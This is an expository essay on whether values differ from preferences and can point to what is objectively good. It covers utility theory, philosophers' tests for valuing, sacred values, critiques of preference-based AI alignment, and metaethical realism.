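# Values, preferences and conviction: can a value point to what is objectively good?

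## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers distinguish a person's preferences, which rank one option above another, from her values, which are the things she believes are worth caring about and by which she judges her own wants. Ana, a doctor, prefers tea to coffee and believes that doctors should tell patients the truth. If her taste in drinks changed next year, she would not mind. If she stopped caring whether her patients heard the truth, she would think herself worse for it. So she seems to believe that she could be right or wrong about truthfulness, but not about tea. Whether she really could be right about a value, and how sure she should be that she is, are questions for metaethics, the study of what claims about value mean and whether anything makes them true.

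### Preference as a ranking

Preference is the more precise of the two notions, and it has a mathematical theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective, comparative evaluation of the form "Ana prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to somebody, so "Ana prefers tea to coffee" is a different claim from "tea is better than coffee". It is comparative, which separates it from desire, a state that draws a person towards something. Ana can want a cup of tea without having compared it with anything.

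The formal account starts from a single relation, "at least as good as" in Ana's judgment. She strictly prefers tea to coffee when she finds tea at least as good as coffee but does not find coffee at least as good as tea. She is indifferent when she finds each at least as good as the other. Theorists usually require this relation to meet two conditions.

One is completeness, which means that for any two options A and B, Ana finds A at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A, or both. This is a demanding condition. A person may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct, and more thought may not help. Often she doesn't need a complete ranking anyway, since someone who knows which of five things she likes best can choose without ranking the other four.

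The other condition is transitivity, which requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The best-known argument for it is the money pump, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she prefers. She walks into a shop with A. The dealer sells her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She now has the stamp she came in with and is thirty cents poorer, and the dealer can begin again. The argument assumes that she will always pay something for a preferred swap, whatever she has already lost. Real people's attitudes are also not always transitive. A drinker given a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, cannot tell any cup from its neighbour and so is indifferent between them,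 yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Many theorists conclude that transitivity is a standard for rational rankings but does not describe actual ones well.

Numbers can usually represent a ranking that is complete and transitive. A utility function *u* gives each option a number so that *u*(A) > *u*(B) exactly when Ana prefers A to B. If she likes tea best, then coffee, then water, then *u*(tea) > *u*(coffee) > *u*(water).

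| | Tea | Coffee | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of numbers | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second set of numbers | 30 | 5 | 1 |

Both rows represent the same ranking. Only the order of the numbers matters, so any other numbers in the same order would represent it equally well. The second row therefore does not show that Ana likes tea six times as much as coffee.

This changes once Ana ranks gambles too. Suppose she can have either coffee for certain or a gamble that yields tea with probability *p* and water otherwise. The expected utility of the gamble is the average of the two utilities, weighted by their chances: *p* × *u*(tea) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(water). At even odds, the first row gives the gamble an expected utility of 2, the same as coffee, so Ana should be indifferent. The second row gives it 15.5 against coffee's 5, so she should strongly prefer the gamble. On the second row, she would be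 indifferent only if the chance of tea fell to 4 in 29, about 14 per cent. The two rows now predict different behaviour, so at most one of them can represent her preferences.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern turned this into a theorem. As Wikipedia (2010) states it, anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms has a utility function whose expected value she always prefers to maximise. Two of the axioms are completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires, roughly, that for any option ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two is exactly as good as having the middle option for certain. Independence requires that mixing the same third outcome into two gambles, in the same proportion, does not change their order. The resulting numbers are fixed except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature in Celsius. Multiplying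 Ana's 3, 2, 1 by ten and adding five gives 35, 25, 15, which keeps the ranking of every gamble the same, whereas 30, 5, 1 would change the ranking of some gambles. It is therefore meaningful to compare the gaps between her numbers, but still not to say that she values one option six times as much as another.

In the modern theory, theorists start with the ranking and construct the numbers to fit it, so even these richer numbers do not measure pleasure. Economists once took utility to be a quantity of pleasure that explained what people chose. *Expected utility* (2002) records the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 warning against confusing the von Neumann–Morgenstern function with the older notion of utility where no risk is involved.

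These axioms don't show which ranking is right. Suppose a colleague of Ana's reverses her order, ranking a comforting lie above an evasive answer and an evasive answer above the truth. Both rankings are complete and transitive, both can be numbered 3, 2, 1, and no dealer can pump money out of either doctor. The axioms rule out circular preferences, but a person can be consistent and still be wrong (if there is such a thing as being wrong here). Philosophers have also used the same logic to represent what is objectively better, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, because "better than" seems to have the same structure whether or not it reports somebody's wishes. The structure of a ranking therefore cannot show on its own whether the ranking expresses someone's wishes or what is objectively better.

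The formalism also has no separate place for values. A person's preferences can include her views about justice and her moral ideals as well as her comforts, so "truth over a comforting lie" enters Ana's ranking in the same way as "tea over coffee". If one expresses a value and the other a taste, the difference must lie in her state of mind or in what she is responding to.

### Valuing, reasons and confidence

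Valuing is a state of mind. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, sets out an influential account by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, on which valuing something for its own sake requires four things. For Ana to value truthfulness in this way, she must believe that it is good or worthy. She must be liable to feel certain emotions about it, such as shame after misleading a patient. She must also be disposed to feel that those emotions are appropriate, whereas someone with a mere hang-up might find her own shame silly. Finally, when deciding what to say, she must tend to treat the fact that a statement would mislead as a reason not to make it.

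Valuing something therefore takes more than believing it is valuable. In *Can We Change Values?*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, the philosopher Agnes Callard tells the economist Robin Hanson that she is glad square dancing exists and thinks it is valuable, but has no interest in doing it. This is not a failing, because a person can recognise the worth of far more things than she has the time or feeling to care about.

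Kubala argues that a person can also value something without believing it worthwhile. In his example, Rafael thinks professional sport a waste of time but gets caught up in the 2008 European football championship while living in Munich. He follows the matches, is frustrated when Spain scores in the final, and finds his frustration appropriate, yet he still doesn't think following football is a worthy pursuit. Kubala points out that Rafael's emotions are about the matches and their results, in answer to the possible objection that what he values is the tournament's atmosphere, which he does think worthwhile. If Kubala is right, some valuing involves no belief that its object is good, and so cannot be correct or mistaken. Ana, by contrast, believes that truthfulness is worth caring about, and because of this belief one can ask whether her value is correct. Philosophers have several tests for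 telling such a value from a strong want, and Ana's shrug about tea is the roughest of them.

A value is derived if it rests on another value. Suppose Ana cares about telling the truth only because informed patients take their medicine. If a lie worked better, she would have no principled reason not to lie. A value can also be derived without being a means to anything. For example, Ana might see honesty as what respect for patients means in a consulting room. Her value is fundamental if she holds it for its own sake and it rests on no further value. Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, locates the difference in the will. On his account, to value something for the sake of something else is to adopt certain reasons because one desires the thing to contribute to other things. Fundamental values are the harder case, because Ana cannot defend one by pointing to what it is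 for.

A value's normative force is its power to give someone a reason, as opposed to merely moving them. Callard says that she wants to stay up late every night and wishes she did not want to. The want moves her, but whether it gives her any reason to stay up is a further question. Scheffler, in *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons*, holds that valuing a relationship for its own sake partly means being disposed to treat the other person's needs as reasons that one would not otherwise have. This describes how the valuer deliberates, but leaves open whether the needs really are reasons, or would be for somebody who did not value the relationship.

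Some views tie goodness closely to reasons. Suikkanen's *Buck-Passing Accounts of Value* describes the best-known version, by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, which holds that being good is having other properties that give people reasons to value the thing. The account is called "buck-passing" because it passes the role of supplying reasons from goodness to those other properties. If truthfulness is good on this account, it is good because of some feature it has, perhaps that it lets patients plan the time they have left, and that feature gives Ana her reason.

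Philosophers also disagree about the link between judging and being moved. Michael Smith's opening paper in the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989) starts from three propositions that are each plausible but seem inconsistent together. The first is that moral judgements express beliefs. The second is that anyone who makes a moral judgement necessarily has some motivation, though perhaps not a decisive one, to act on it. The third is that motivation consists partly of desires. But a belief about how things are does not seem to guarantee any particular desire, so if Ana's judgement that she ought to tell the truth is just a belief, it is hard to see why it must move her. Much of metaethics consists of deciding which of the three to give up or how to reconcile them.

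A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 for certainty that something is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. Decision theorists often read the probabilities in an expected-utility calculation as credences, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* the formalism doesn't require this, and von Neumann and Morgenstern used objective chances. Conviction, by contrast, is a settled readiness to act on a value under pressure without reopening the question each time. Ana might have a credence of 0.9 that truthfulness is good, and she shows conviction if a patient's son begs her to lie and say that the scan was clear, and she refuses without reconsidering whether to be truthful.

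A person can have a credence below 1 without wavering. On Minds Almost Meeting, Callard says that she is about 80 per cent sure it is not snowing outside and yet does not doubt it, because doubting is the activity of calling a belief into question. Hanson answers that anything short of full certainty at least leaves room for doubt. Both can be right, since Ana may have room to doubt her value without calling it into question on every ward round.

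### Two readings of "true direction"

People who say that a value gives them a true direction may mean that it keeps them steady. Ana's commitment to honesty organises her working life, and she would struggle to know how to act without it. But a value can keep someone steady whether or not it points to what is objectively good. The colleague who lies to spare his patients may have done so consistently for thirty years, and his value guides him as firmly as Ana's guides her.

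In the other sense, the compass sense, a value is a true direction if it points to what is in fact good, no matter who holds it, so people who lack it are missing something. Holding a value steadily is no evidence of this, since the colleague does that too. Someone may also hold a correct value weakly and drop it at the first awkward conversation. The dispute is about the compass sense, and "true direction" has that sense from here on.

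Asking whether Ana's value is a true direction means asking three questions. Is there anything for her to be right about? If so, would it give a reason to act both to her and to someone who doesn't care? And would she be justified in being confident that she is right?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. Suppose it is a fact that truthfulness is good. The colleague might accept this and ask what it has to do with him, and philosophers who agree about the fact can disagree about whether he has a reason to change. Even if he does, Ana may have picked up her belief at a medical school that could as easily have taught her the opposite. She might then be right by luck and have little ground for confidence. It is also possible that there are no facts about goodness apart from what people care about, but that Ana's own commitments still give her a reason to be honest,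 and that she can be quite sure of that reason.

Metaethical positions divide mainly over whether there is anything to be right about. Realism is the view that some value claims are true whatever anyone thinks, wants or would want. Such claims are "stance-independent", or "objective" in the strong sense. Ideal-attitude theory is the view that valuable things are those we would value under ideal conditions, such as full information, a calm mood and no errors of reasoning. Constructivism is the view that value claims are true when they follow from the standpoint of a valuing agent, so Ana's claim that honesty is good is true if it follows from what she is already committed to in valuing anything. Expressivism is the view that value claims, including Ana's, express attitudes or plans and do not describe facts. Error theory is the view that value claims are meant to state objective facts but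 there are no such facts, so Ana is mistaken when she calls honesty good and her colleague is equally mistaken when he calls kind lies good.

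## Telling a value from a preference

Ana can ask whether her value is correct only if it really is a value, and a strong want is easy to mistake for one. Every test philosophers have proposed for telling the two apart gives the wrong answer in some cases.

### Losing the want

Suppose a chemist offers Ana, a doctor, two pills. One would remove her liking for tea. The other would remove her concern for telling patients the truth, and would leave her contented and popular but lying whenever it was easier. She might take the tea pill for a small reward. She would refuse the honesty pill, even though she would be happy afterwards, because she thinks she would still owe her patients the truth after she had stopped caring whether they got it.

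Parfit (1984) draws the distinction behind this test in *Reasons and Persons*. Some desires are conditional on their own persistence. If Parfit wants to swim when the moon rises, he probably wants to do so only if he still feels like it then. Many desires for things we expect to enjoy are like this, because we wouldn't enjoy them once the desire had gone. Other desires have no such condition. Parfit imagines that a stranger on a train tells him her life's ambitions, and by the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows that they will never meet again and that his desire will soon fade. The clearest cases are desires about what happens after one's death. Someone who believes that death is the end and wants Venice to survive him can't want this only on condition that he goes on wanting it.

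Unlike her desire for tea, Ana's concern for honesty is unconditional. But an unconditional desire need not express a value. In another of Parfit's examples, from the age of 7 to 24 he most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later came to want something else. He then lost the desire without deciding that poetry was any less worthwhile. There are far more worthwhile things than anyone can care about, and a person can stop caring about one and start caring about another without changing her view of their worth. By contrast, if Ana came to think that honesty didn't matter, she would have changed her mind about what is worth wanting.

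This difference affects how people should treat changes they can foresee. Parfit borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a young man values spontaneity and frequent risks but expects to value security and status in twenty years. If these were mere preferences, it would be prudent to keep both ways of life open. But Parfit argues that if the young man thinks his future values are worthless, he cannot rationally give them the same weight as his present ones, just as he cannot now believe something he thinks is false. The young man might reply that people grow wiser with age. Parfit answers that if the young man can predict a particular change and expects it to be an improvement, he has in effect already changed his mind.

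The pill test can also give conflicting answers. The philosopher Gary Watson points out in *Free Agency* (1975) that we value some activities only because we have an appetite for them. A good dinner is worth having when food appeals to us, so it seems to be a preference, like tea. Yet many people would refuse a pill that ended their hunger for good and left them to live on capsules, because they think a life with appetite is better. The answer therefore depends on whether we ask if dinner would still matter without the appetite or if we would give up the appetite itself.

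Refusing the pill also doesn't show that a value is correct. A zealot who believes heretics deserve punishment will refuse a pill that would make him tolerant, and he will give the same kind of reason as Ana: heresy would still be wicked after he stopped minding it.

### Wanting to want

People also favor some of their own desires over others. Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have a certain desire. A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. A doctor who treats addicts, for example, might want to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients, but have no wish to take it. Frankfurt therefore picks out "second-order volitions", in which a person wants a particular desire to move her to act.

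He illustrates the idea with addicts who all have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. When he gives in, he can intelligibly say that the craving moved him against his will. The wanton addict may have the same conflict, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. "Wanton" is Frankfurt's word for any creature without second-order volitions, including young children and animals. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded.

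Endorsement works well as a test for wants that a person disowns, such as Callard's nightly wish to stay up late. But the willing addict fully endorses his craving, and he need not think that taking the drug is good or worthy. Frankfurt accepts this, writing in a note that second-order volitions are evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences, and that a person may form them capriciously. David Lewis went further and identified valuing with desiring to desire, so the problem with endorsement affects his account too.

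Watson argues that a second-order desire is just another desire. If the unwilling addict's craving conflicts with his wish to abstain, a desire about those desires adds to the conflict without showing why it is more his own than the others. He might be a wanton about his second-order desires, not caring which of them wins, and a third-order desire would raise the same question. Frankfurt foresaw this regress and replied that when someone commits himself decisively to a desire, no question about higher orders remains. Watson finds this arbitrary, because stopping at a desire doesn't give it any authority. Scanlon writes in *Reasons and Passions* that Frankfurt, in later articles, came to ask whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with some of his higher-order desires.

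On Watson's own account, Ana usually starts by asking which course of action is most worth taking, not by inspecting her desires. She concludes that she should tell the patient the truth, and for that reason wants her desire to tell it to prevail. Watson says that a person's values are the principles and ends she would put forward, in a cool and honest moment, as defining a good and defensible life. She can want something more or less than she values it, and sometimes she wants something she doesn't value at all. A squash player who is losing badly may feel an urge to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. He assigns no value to doing this, so he isn't weighing the pleasure of it against the consequences.

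Watson's account explains Ana better than Frankfurt's does because it includes her belief that honesty is good. But it is harder to apply because, as Watson concedes, the picture of people with articulate, coherent ideals is partly a fiction. He also notes that a strong desire can colour someone's judgement while it lasts, so that she sincerely calls its object good and regrets doing so the next day. His account therefore relies on what a person judges to be good in a cool moment.

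### Ranking wants as worthy or base

If evaluation comes before endorsement, we can ask what kind of evaluation it is. *Responsibility for Self* (Taylor, 1976) distinguishes two kinds of evaluator. A simple weigher who is hungry but also wants to swim may put off lunch so that she can do both. She considers an option good simply because she desires it, and she gives one up only when circumstances prevent her from having both. A strong evaluator also judges desires as noble or base, courageous or cowardly, or deep or superficial, and may reject a desire as unworthy even when she could satisfy it without giving up anything else.

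Taylor supports the distinction by comparing two kinds of conflict. Lunch and swimming conflict only because of timing, so a different timetable would let us do both. Running away conflicts with being courageous whatever the timetable, because courage partly consists in resisting the impulse to run. We can't understand courage without understanding cowardice, though we can understand the pleasure of eating without knowing anything about swimming. For Ana, avoiding the comforting lie is part of what being honest means, so the two would conflict however she arranged her time.

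Taylor also uses this to argue that people do not simply choose their values. The philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man torn between staying with his ailing mother and joining the French Resistance, and concluded that the young man had no grounds for deciding and must just choose. Taylor replies that the case is painful only because both claims bind the young man before he chooses. If his choice created the claims, he could end the dilemma by declaring one of them void, and he could create a terrible dilemma about whether to buy an ice cream. The argument is good evidence about how values seem to those who hold them. It doesn't show that anything independent makes the claims valid, since an upbringing could also make a claim feel binding before any choice.

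Contrast can mislead because a person can often describe the same want in the language of values or of preferences. In Taylor's example, a man who overeats may see himself as degraded by an appetite he ought to master. A friend tells him that this view is a hang-up left over from childhood fears, and that the real issues are his cholesterol and whether he can climb the stairs. Taylor thinks one description may be more accurate than the other, but we can't tell which from the man's use of the word "degraded".

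People also apply the language of worth to matters of taste. A coffee enthusiast may call instant coffee vulgar and feel ashamed to serve it, but perhaps he only has a strong preference. Someone may also have values without using this language. A nurse who gives up her holidays to sit with dying patients may never have called anything noble or base. Taylor associates strong evaluation with being articulate, yet it would be odd to conclude that the nurse has no values because she doesn't talk about them.

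### The whole pattern

The nurse's value shows in what she notices and how she spends her time. In *Equality and Tradition*, Scheffler asks how valuing something differs from wanting it or wanting to want it. His four conditions require belief, fitting emotion and responsiveness to reasons together, so they test for a whole pattern. Svavarsdóttir (2020) also treats valuing as a pattern, describing it as an attitude that grounds stable dispositions to feel, be motivated and deliberate in certain ways, and to pay attention to the valued thing and whatever seems related to it.

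A pattern of reactions is harder to fake than a single one, even to oneself. Parfit's former poet still believes that poetry is as worthwhile as ever, but if he no longer minds whether he writes and sees no reason to, he has stopped valuing being a poet. Guilt without the belief isn't enough either. Watson describes a man who was raised to think that divorce is always wrong. He now sees nothing to justify continuing his own marriage, but still recoils from ending it. He may even say "divorce is wicked" and feel guilty. On Watson's view, this is an acquired aversion and not a value, because the man no longer judges that he should stay. The same follows from Scheffler's account if the man thinks his guilt is misplaced.

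The pattern still doesn't settle every case. Rafael, Kubala's reluctant football fan, had the emotions without the belief. If he valued football anyway, as Kubala thinks, then the belief is typical of valuing but not required. A surgeon numbed by overwork may go on telling patients the truth and believe that she should, yet feel nothing when she fails. Scheffler's conditions, read strictly, imply that she has stopped valuing honesty, but it seems more natural to say that she still values it and is exhausted.

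Joshua Knobe and Erica Roedder (2009) studied how people decide whether someone values something. In *The Ordinary Concept of Valuing*, they gave people stories about a man called George whose beliefs and feelings conflict. In one version, George believes that he ought to favour his own race but feels an unwanted pull towards racial equality. In the other, he believes in equality but feels an unwanted pull towards discrimination. Although George's psychology has the same structure in both versions, people were more willing to say that he valued equality in the first than that he valued discrimination in the second. Knobe and Roedder concluded that moral goodness is part of the ordinary concept of valuing, so we more readily say that someone values a thing when we think the thing is good.

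Critics think the result shows only how we interpret other people. When someone's attitudes conflict, we may charitably suppose he has further beliefs and wants that bring him closer to the good, and credit him with valuing equality because of those. On this view, valuing itself is purely psychological. Another critic studied when people attribute desires and moral beliefs, and traced Knobe and Roedder's pattern to biases in how we read other minds. The experiments don't decide between these explanations, but on any of them, an observer's own morals can affect whether she thinks someone values something. Someone who admires Ana will readily say that she values honesty, and may conclude too hastily that her colleague, who lies out of kindness, merely prefers a quiet life.

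### Refusing to trade

Observers might avoid this bias by looking at what people will exchange. Ana would give up tea for a year for a few hundred dollars, but she would be insulted if someone offered her money to deceive a patient. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) studied such refusals among Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. They asked each group about hypothetical peace deals that required giving up something important to it, such as land or the refugees' right of return. Some participants saw only the compromise, while others saw it with a material benefit added or with the other side also giving up something it held sacred.

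Among people who thought the issue sacred, meaning not open to compromise for any benefit, the material offer increased anger and support for violence, while a painful concession by the other side reduced both. People who didn't think the issue sacred opposed the deal less when its terms improved. If the first group had merely put a very high price on the land, extra money might have failed to persuade them, but it shouldn't have made them angrier. The finding is good evidence that some commitments do not work like prices. It isn't evidence that the commitments are correct, because people on both sides refused to trade away claims that conflict with each other.

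An absolute refusal also has an exact meaning in the theory of preference. Suppose Ana ranks outcomes by honesty first and uses money only to break ties. (Theorists call this a lexicographic ranking, because dictionaries order words in the same way.) Give an honest consultation an honesty score of 1 and a lie a score of 0, and consider three outcomes:

| Outcome | Honesty | Money |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $100 |
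| B | 1 | $0 |
| C | 0 | $1,000,000 |

Ana ranks A above B and B above C, and her ranking is complete and transitive. The continuity axiom requires some probability *p* at which a gamble giving A with probability *p* and C otherwise is as good as B. No such probability exists. If *p* is 1, the gamble is A, which is better than B. If *p* is any lower, the gamble's expected honesty is *p*, which is less than B's score of 1, and no amount of money can make up the difference. So no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function can represent her preferences.

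Hardly anyone lives by such a ranking. Ana still values honesty when she goes home at six without rereading her letters to patients, even though she is accepting a small chance that one of them is misleading in exchange for an evening off. Parents who work overtime still value time with their children. People also refuse to trade things for reasons unrelated to their worth, as an addict may refuse to give up his supply.

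Sometimes a person doesn't trade because she can't rank the options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a critique of building AI systems to satisfy human preferences, gives the example of someone who must choose between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a prosperous country with no political freedom. She may prefer neither without being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, adding a hundred dollars to one option should make her prefer it, but if her values have no common scale, she may still prefer neither.

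The philosopher Mark Sagoff, in *Values and Preferences* (1986), objects to pricing such commitments at all. He contrasts what people want as consumers with what they judge right as citizens. Ana might drive to work because she dislikes the bus, but vote for a tax on driving because she thinks the city ought to have cleaner air. An economist who asks how much she would pay for clean air is treating her vote as one more want. Sagoff thinks the vote expresses a judgement about what the community should do, which others should assess by the reasons for it. The contrast is useful, but a person's role doesn't determine whether she is expressing a want or a judgement. People sometimes vote for a tax cut because they want the money, or boycott a shop on principle.

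### Whether preferences already include values

A defender of preferences can accept all of this and deny that it counts against his view. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), holds that a preference is a total comparative evaluation, which takes account of everything the person thinks relevant to ranking the options. If Ana prefers the truth to a comforting lie, that preference already takes account of her honesty, her sympathy for the patient and her dislike of awkward conversations. Contrasting "her values" with "her preferences" would then be contrasting part of her evaluation with the whole.

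This position is strong because it explains how Ana acts when her values conflict, which a list of her values could not do alone. Hausman also doesn't identify preferences with choices, so he can accept that a man who drinks poisoned wine, believing it safe, has no preference for poison. But different values can lead to the same preference, just as different items can add up to the same bill, so we can't infer Ana's values from her preference alone.

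Suppose Ana and another doctor, Ben, both rank the full truth above an evasive answer and an evasive answer above a comforting lie. Ana does so because she values honesty, and Ben because he believes informed patients are more likely to take their medicine. Then a large trial finds that patients who hear comforting lies take their medicine most reliably.

| | Full truth | Evasive answer | Comforting lie |
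|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, before the trial | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben, before the trial | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ana, after the trial | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben, after the trial | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The two doctors made identical choices until the trial, and nobody could have predicted from their rankings that they would then choose differently. A change of taste could also have made their choices differ. If Ben had told the truth only because he enjoyed frank conversations, he would have started lying once he tired of them, while Ana would have kept telling the truth.

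The preference theorist will answer that the table describes the options too coarsely. If it had included "the full truth, in a world where lies work better", Ana and Ben would have ranked that option differently from each other. This is right, and a sufficiently detailed ranking can represent the difference between them. But to know to ask about that option, someone had to suspect already that one doctor cared about honesty and the other about results. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make the same point about integrity in *Full-Stack Alignment*. One could ask a person to make infinitely many comparisons, and only someone who already understands integrity will know which of them would reveal it.

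We learn even less from choices alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. Her purchases fit a utility function on which she likes apples more than oranges, but they fit equally well a function that gives a utility of one to exactly that sequence of purchases. They even fit the hypothesis that she has the opposite preferences and is trying to satisfy them as little as possible. We rule out the silly explanations by assuming things about what people care about and how they think, and those assumptions don't come from the purchases.

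Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people construct preferences from reasons and values. "Preferable" is a thin concept, because it ranks one option above another without giving a reason. "Honest" and "helpful" are thick concepts, which describe an action as well as commending it. They model a decision in three stages. Ana first evaluates her options under each concept separately, asking which answer is honest and which is kind. She then tries to weigh these verdicts against one another, and may find some options impossible to compare. Finally, she acts on whatever ranking results. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim that people go through these stages every time, since habit can replace them. The second stage produces Hausman's total evaluation, and the model also records what went into it. Someone with that record can work out how Ana would judge a case she has never faced.

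Edelman and colleagues, who include some of the same authors, stress that a preference ranking can reflect many things besides values. If two people put their careers before their relationships, one from ambition and the other because of social pressure, their preferences will look identical. The same ranking might also reflect addiction or a passing fad. Economists have tried to fix this by excluding choices made under addiction, or by "laundering" preferences to remove errors and bias. But deciding which conditions disqualify a choice requires a view about what is good for people or what counts as an authentic want, and no ranking contains that view. The criticism is fair, though it applies to anyone who tries to separate values from other wants, including Edelman and colleagues.

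They accept this and propose "thick models of value", structured descriptions that limit what may count as a value without dictating which values anyone should hold. In their main example, a language model interviews people about a difficult choice, such as how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A survey of preferences would divide people into those who want the chatbot to recommend an abortion and those who don't, and asking them for written principles would produce slogans. The model instead asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response, such as whether it is kind or supportive. What a person names counts as a value only if they don't treat it merely as a means to something else. They acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working implementations.

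A sincere zealot could pass this interview too, by explaining that he attends to whether people are heretics and does so for its own sake. Edelman and colleagues partly answer this by asking whether one value improves on another, for instance by correcting an error or omission in it. Ana might say that her colleague's kindness leaves out the patient's right to plan the time he has left. But calling this an omission assumes that there is something a value can get wrong.

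## Saying what would make the value correct

If a value can be incorrect, there must be a standard it can fall short of. In his dialogue *Euthyphro*, Plato asks where such a standard could come from. Euthyphro is about to prosecute his own father for murder, and is sure that this is pious. Socrates asks him what piety is, and Euthyphro eventually answers that it is what all the gods love. Socrates then asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them.

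We can ask the same question about people. Is honesty valuable because we value it, or do we value it because it is valuable? Two people can agree about which things are valuable but disagree about why they are. *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy* (Kirwin, 2023) quotes a passage in which Frankfurt says that his love for his children makes them valuable to him, and that it doesn't come from recognising their value. Kirwin thinks that being a parent instead helps someone see a value the child already has. Both accounts fit the same devoted parent, so we can't choose between them by watching how parents behave.

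On the crudest version of the view that our attitudes come first, whatever Ana wants more is better for her. Rast (2024), in *Better-Making Properties and the Objectivity of Value Disagreement*, objects that wanting and being better behave differently over time. If Ana wanted a post at a famous hospital last year and now finds it miserable, it is still true that she wanted it then. But she will say that she misjudged the post and it was never better for her, not that it was better last year and has since become worse. This is a good objection to the crude view, but it doesn't refute the view that good things are those Ana would want if she knew how they would turn out, because a better-informed Ana would have foreseen the misery.

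### Facts that no attitude makes true

Non-naturalist realists hold that honesty is valuable whatever anyone feels about it, and that its value is not a fact of psychology, biology or any other science. G. E. Moore gave the best-known argument for this in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Suppose "good" meant "pleasant". Then "this is pleasant, but is it good?" would mean "this is pleasant, but is it pleasant?", and nobody who understood the words could wonder about the answer. Yet people do wonder whether some pleasures are good. Moore thought the question would stay open under any definition, including "what we desire to desire". He concluded that goodness is a simple property that nobody can define.

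The usual reply is that people who understood the word "water" could once wonder whether water was H₂O, even though it is. An open question may therefore show only that two expressions differ in meaning, even if they refer to the same property. Derek Parfit answers in *On What Matters* (2011) that such discoveries are possible only when a concept leaves a gap for science to fill. Our concept of heat, for example, is the concept of whatever property melts ice and burns skin, and physicists found out which property that is. He thinks our concept of a reason has no such gap. Naturalists deny this, so the open question argument doesn't refute them, but they still have to explain why goodness is more like heat than it seems.

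Parfit compares truths about value to mathematical truths, which hold without being facts about objects in space and time. Rast uses "domain pluralism" for the underlying idea that physicists, mathematicians and people reasoning about morality each establish truths in a different way. On this view, "honesty is good in itself" is true because of what honesty is like. Someone who gets this wrong has a false belief, and everyone could make the same mistake at once. If Ana is right, her colleague is missing something even if no amount of reflection would make him care. Non-naturalism therefore allows for true directions in the fullest sense, but it explains little about what value facts are, and it needs some account of how anyone could know them.

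David Enoch, in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), offers a further argument for realism, based on deliberation. When Ana wonders whether to tell a frightened patient the truth, she is trying to find out what she has most reason to do. Enoch argues that she can't stop deliberating altogether, and that deliberating makes no sense unless there are truths about what she has most reason to do. Physicists are entitled to believe in electrons because their explanations need them, and he thinks we are likewise entitled to believe in truths about reasons because our deliberation needs them. A critic can reply that electrons' role in explaining observations is evidence that they exist, whereas needing something for an activity isn't evidence that it exists.

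Enoch's other argument is about compromise. If two friends want to spend the afternoon together and one prefers tennis while the other prefers a film, neither should insist on their own choice, and tossing a coin would be fair. Suppose Ana and her colleague have to agree on what to tell a patient. If her honesty were just another preference, she ought to accept a coin toss too. But most of us think she may stand her ground, as she could if they disagreed about the dose of a drug. This is strong evidence against the view that moral claims merely report preferences. Defenders of more sophisticated views that start from attitudes can reply that Ana's commitment is a different kind of attitude from a liking for tennis, and needn't give way as that liking should.

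### The traveller who wanted milk

Peter Railton thinks a realist can do without non-natural facts. In "Moral Realism", a 1986 essay reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (Railton 2003), he describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, but clear fluids would soon make him better.

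To say what is good for Lonnie, Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind and surroundings and makes no errors in reasoning from ends to means. Railton then asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want if he were about to find himself in Lonnie's place, rather than what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself. He would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Something is intrinsically good for a person if it is in his interest in this sense without reference to any of his other interests.

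Railton says the claim is true because of the facts that Lonnie-Plus would be responding to, such as the dehydration, the effects of milk and Lonnie's existing tastes. These facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would want what he does, much as a patient's illness explains a good doctor's diagnosis. This separates Railton's theory from the similar view that things are good because an improved version of us would want them. But the theory still uses the wants of Lonnie-Plus to pick out which facts matter, and a stricter realist will ask why those wants should have that role.

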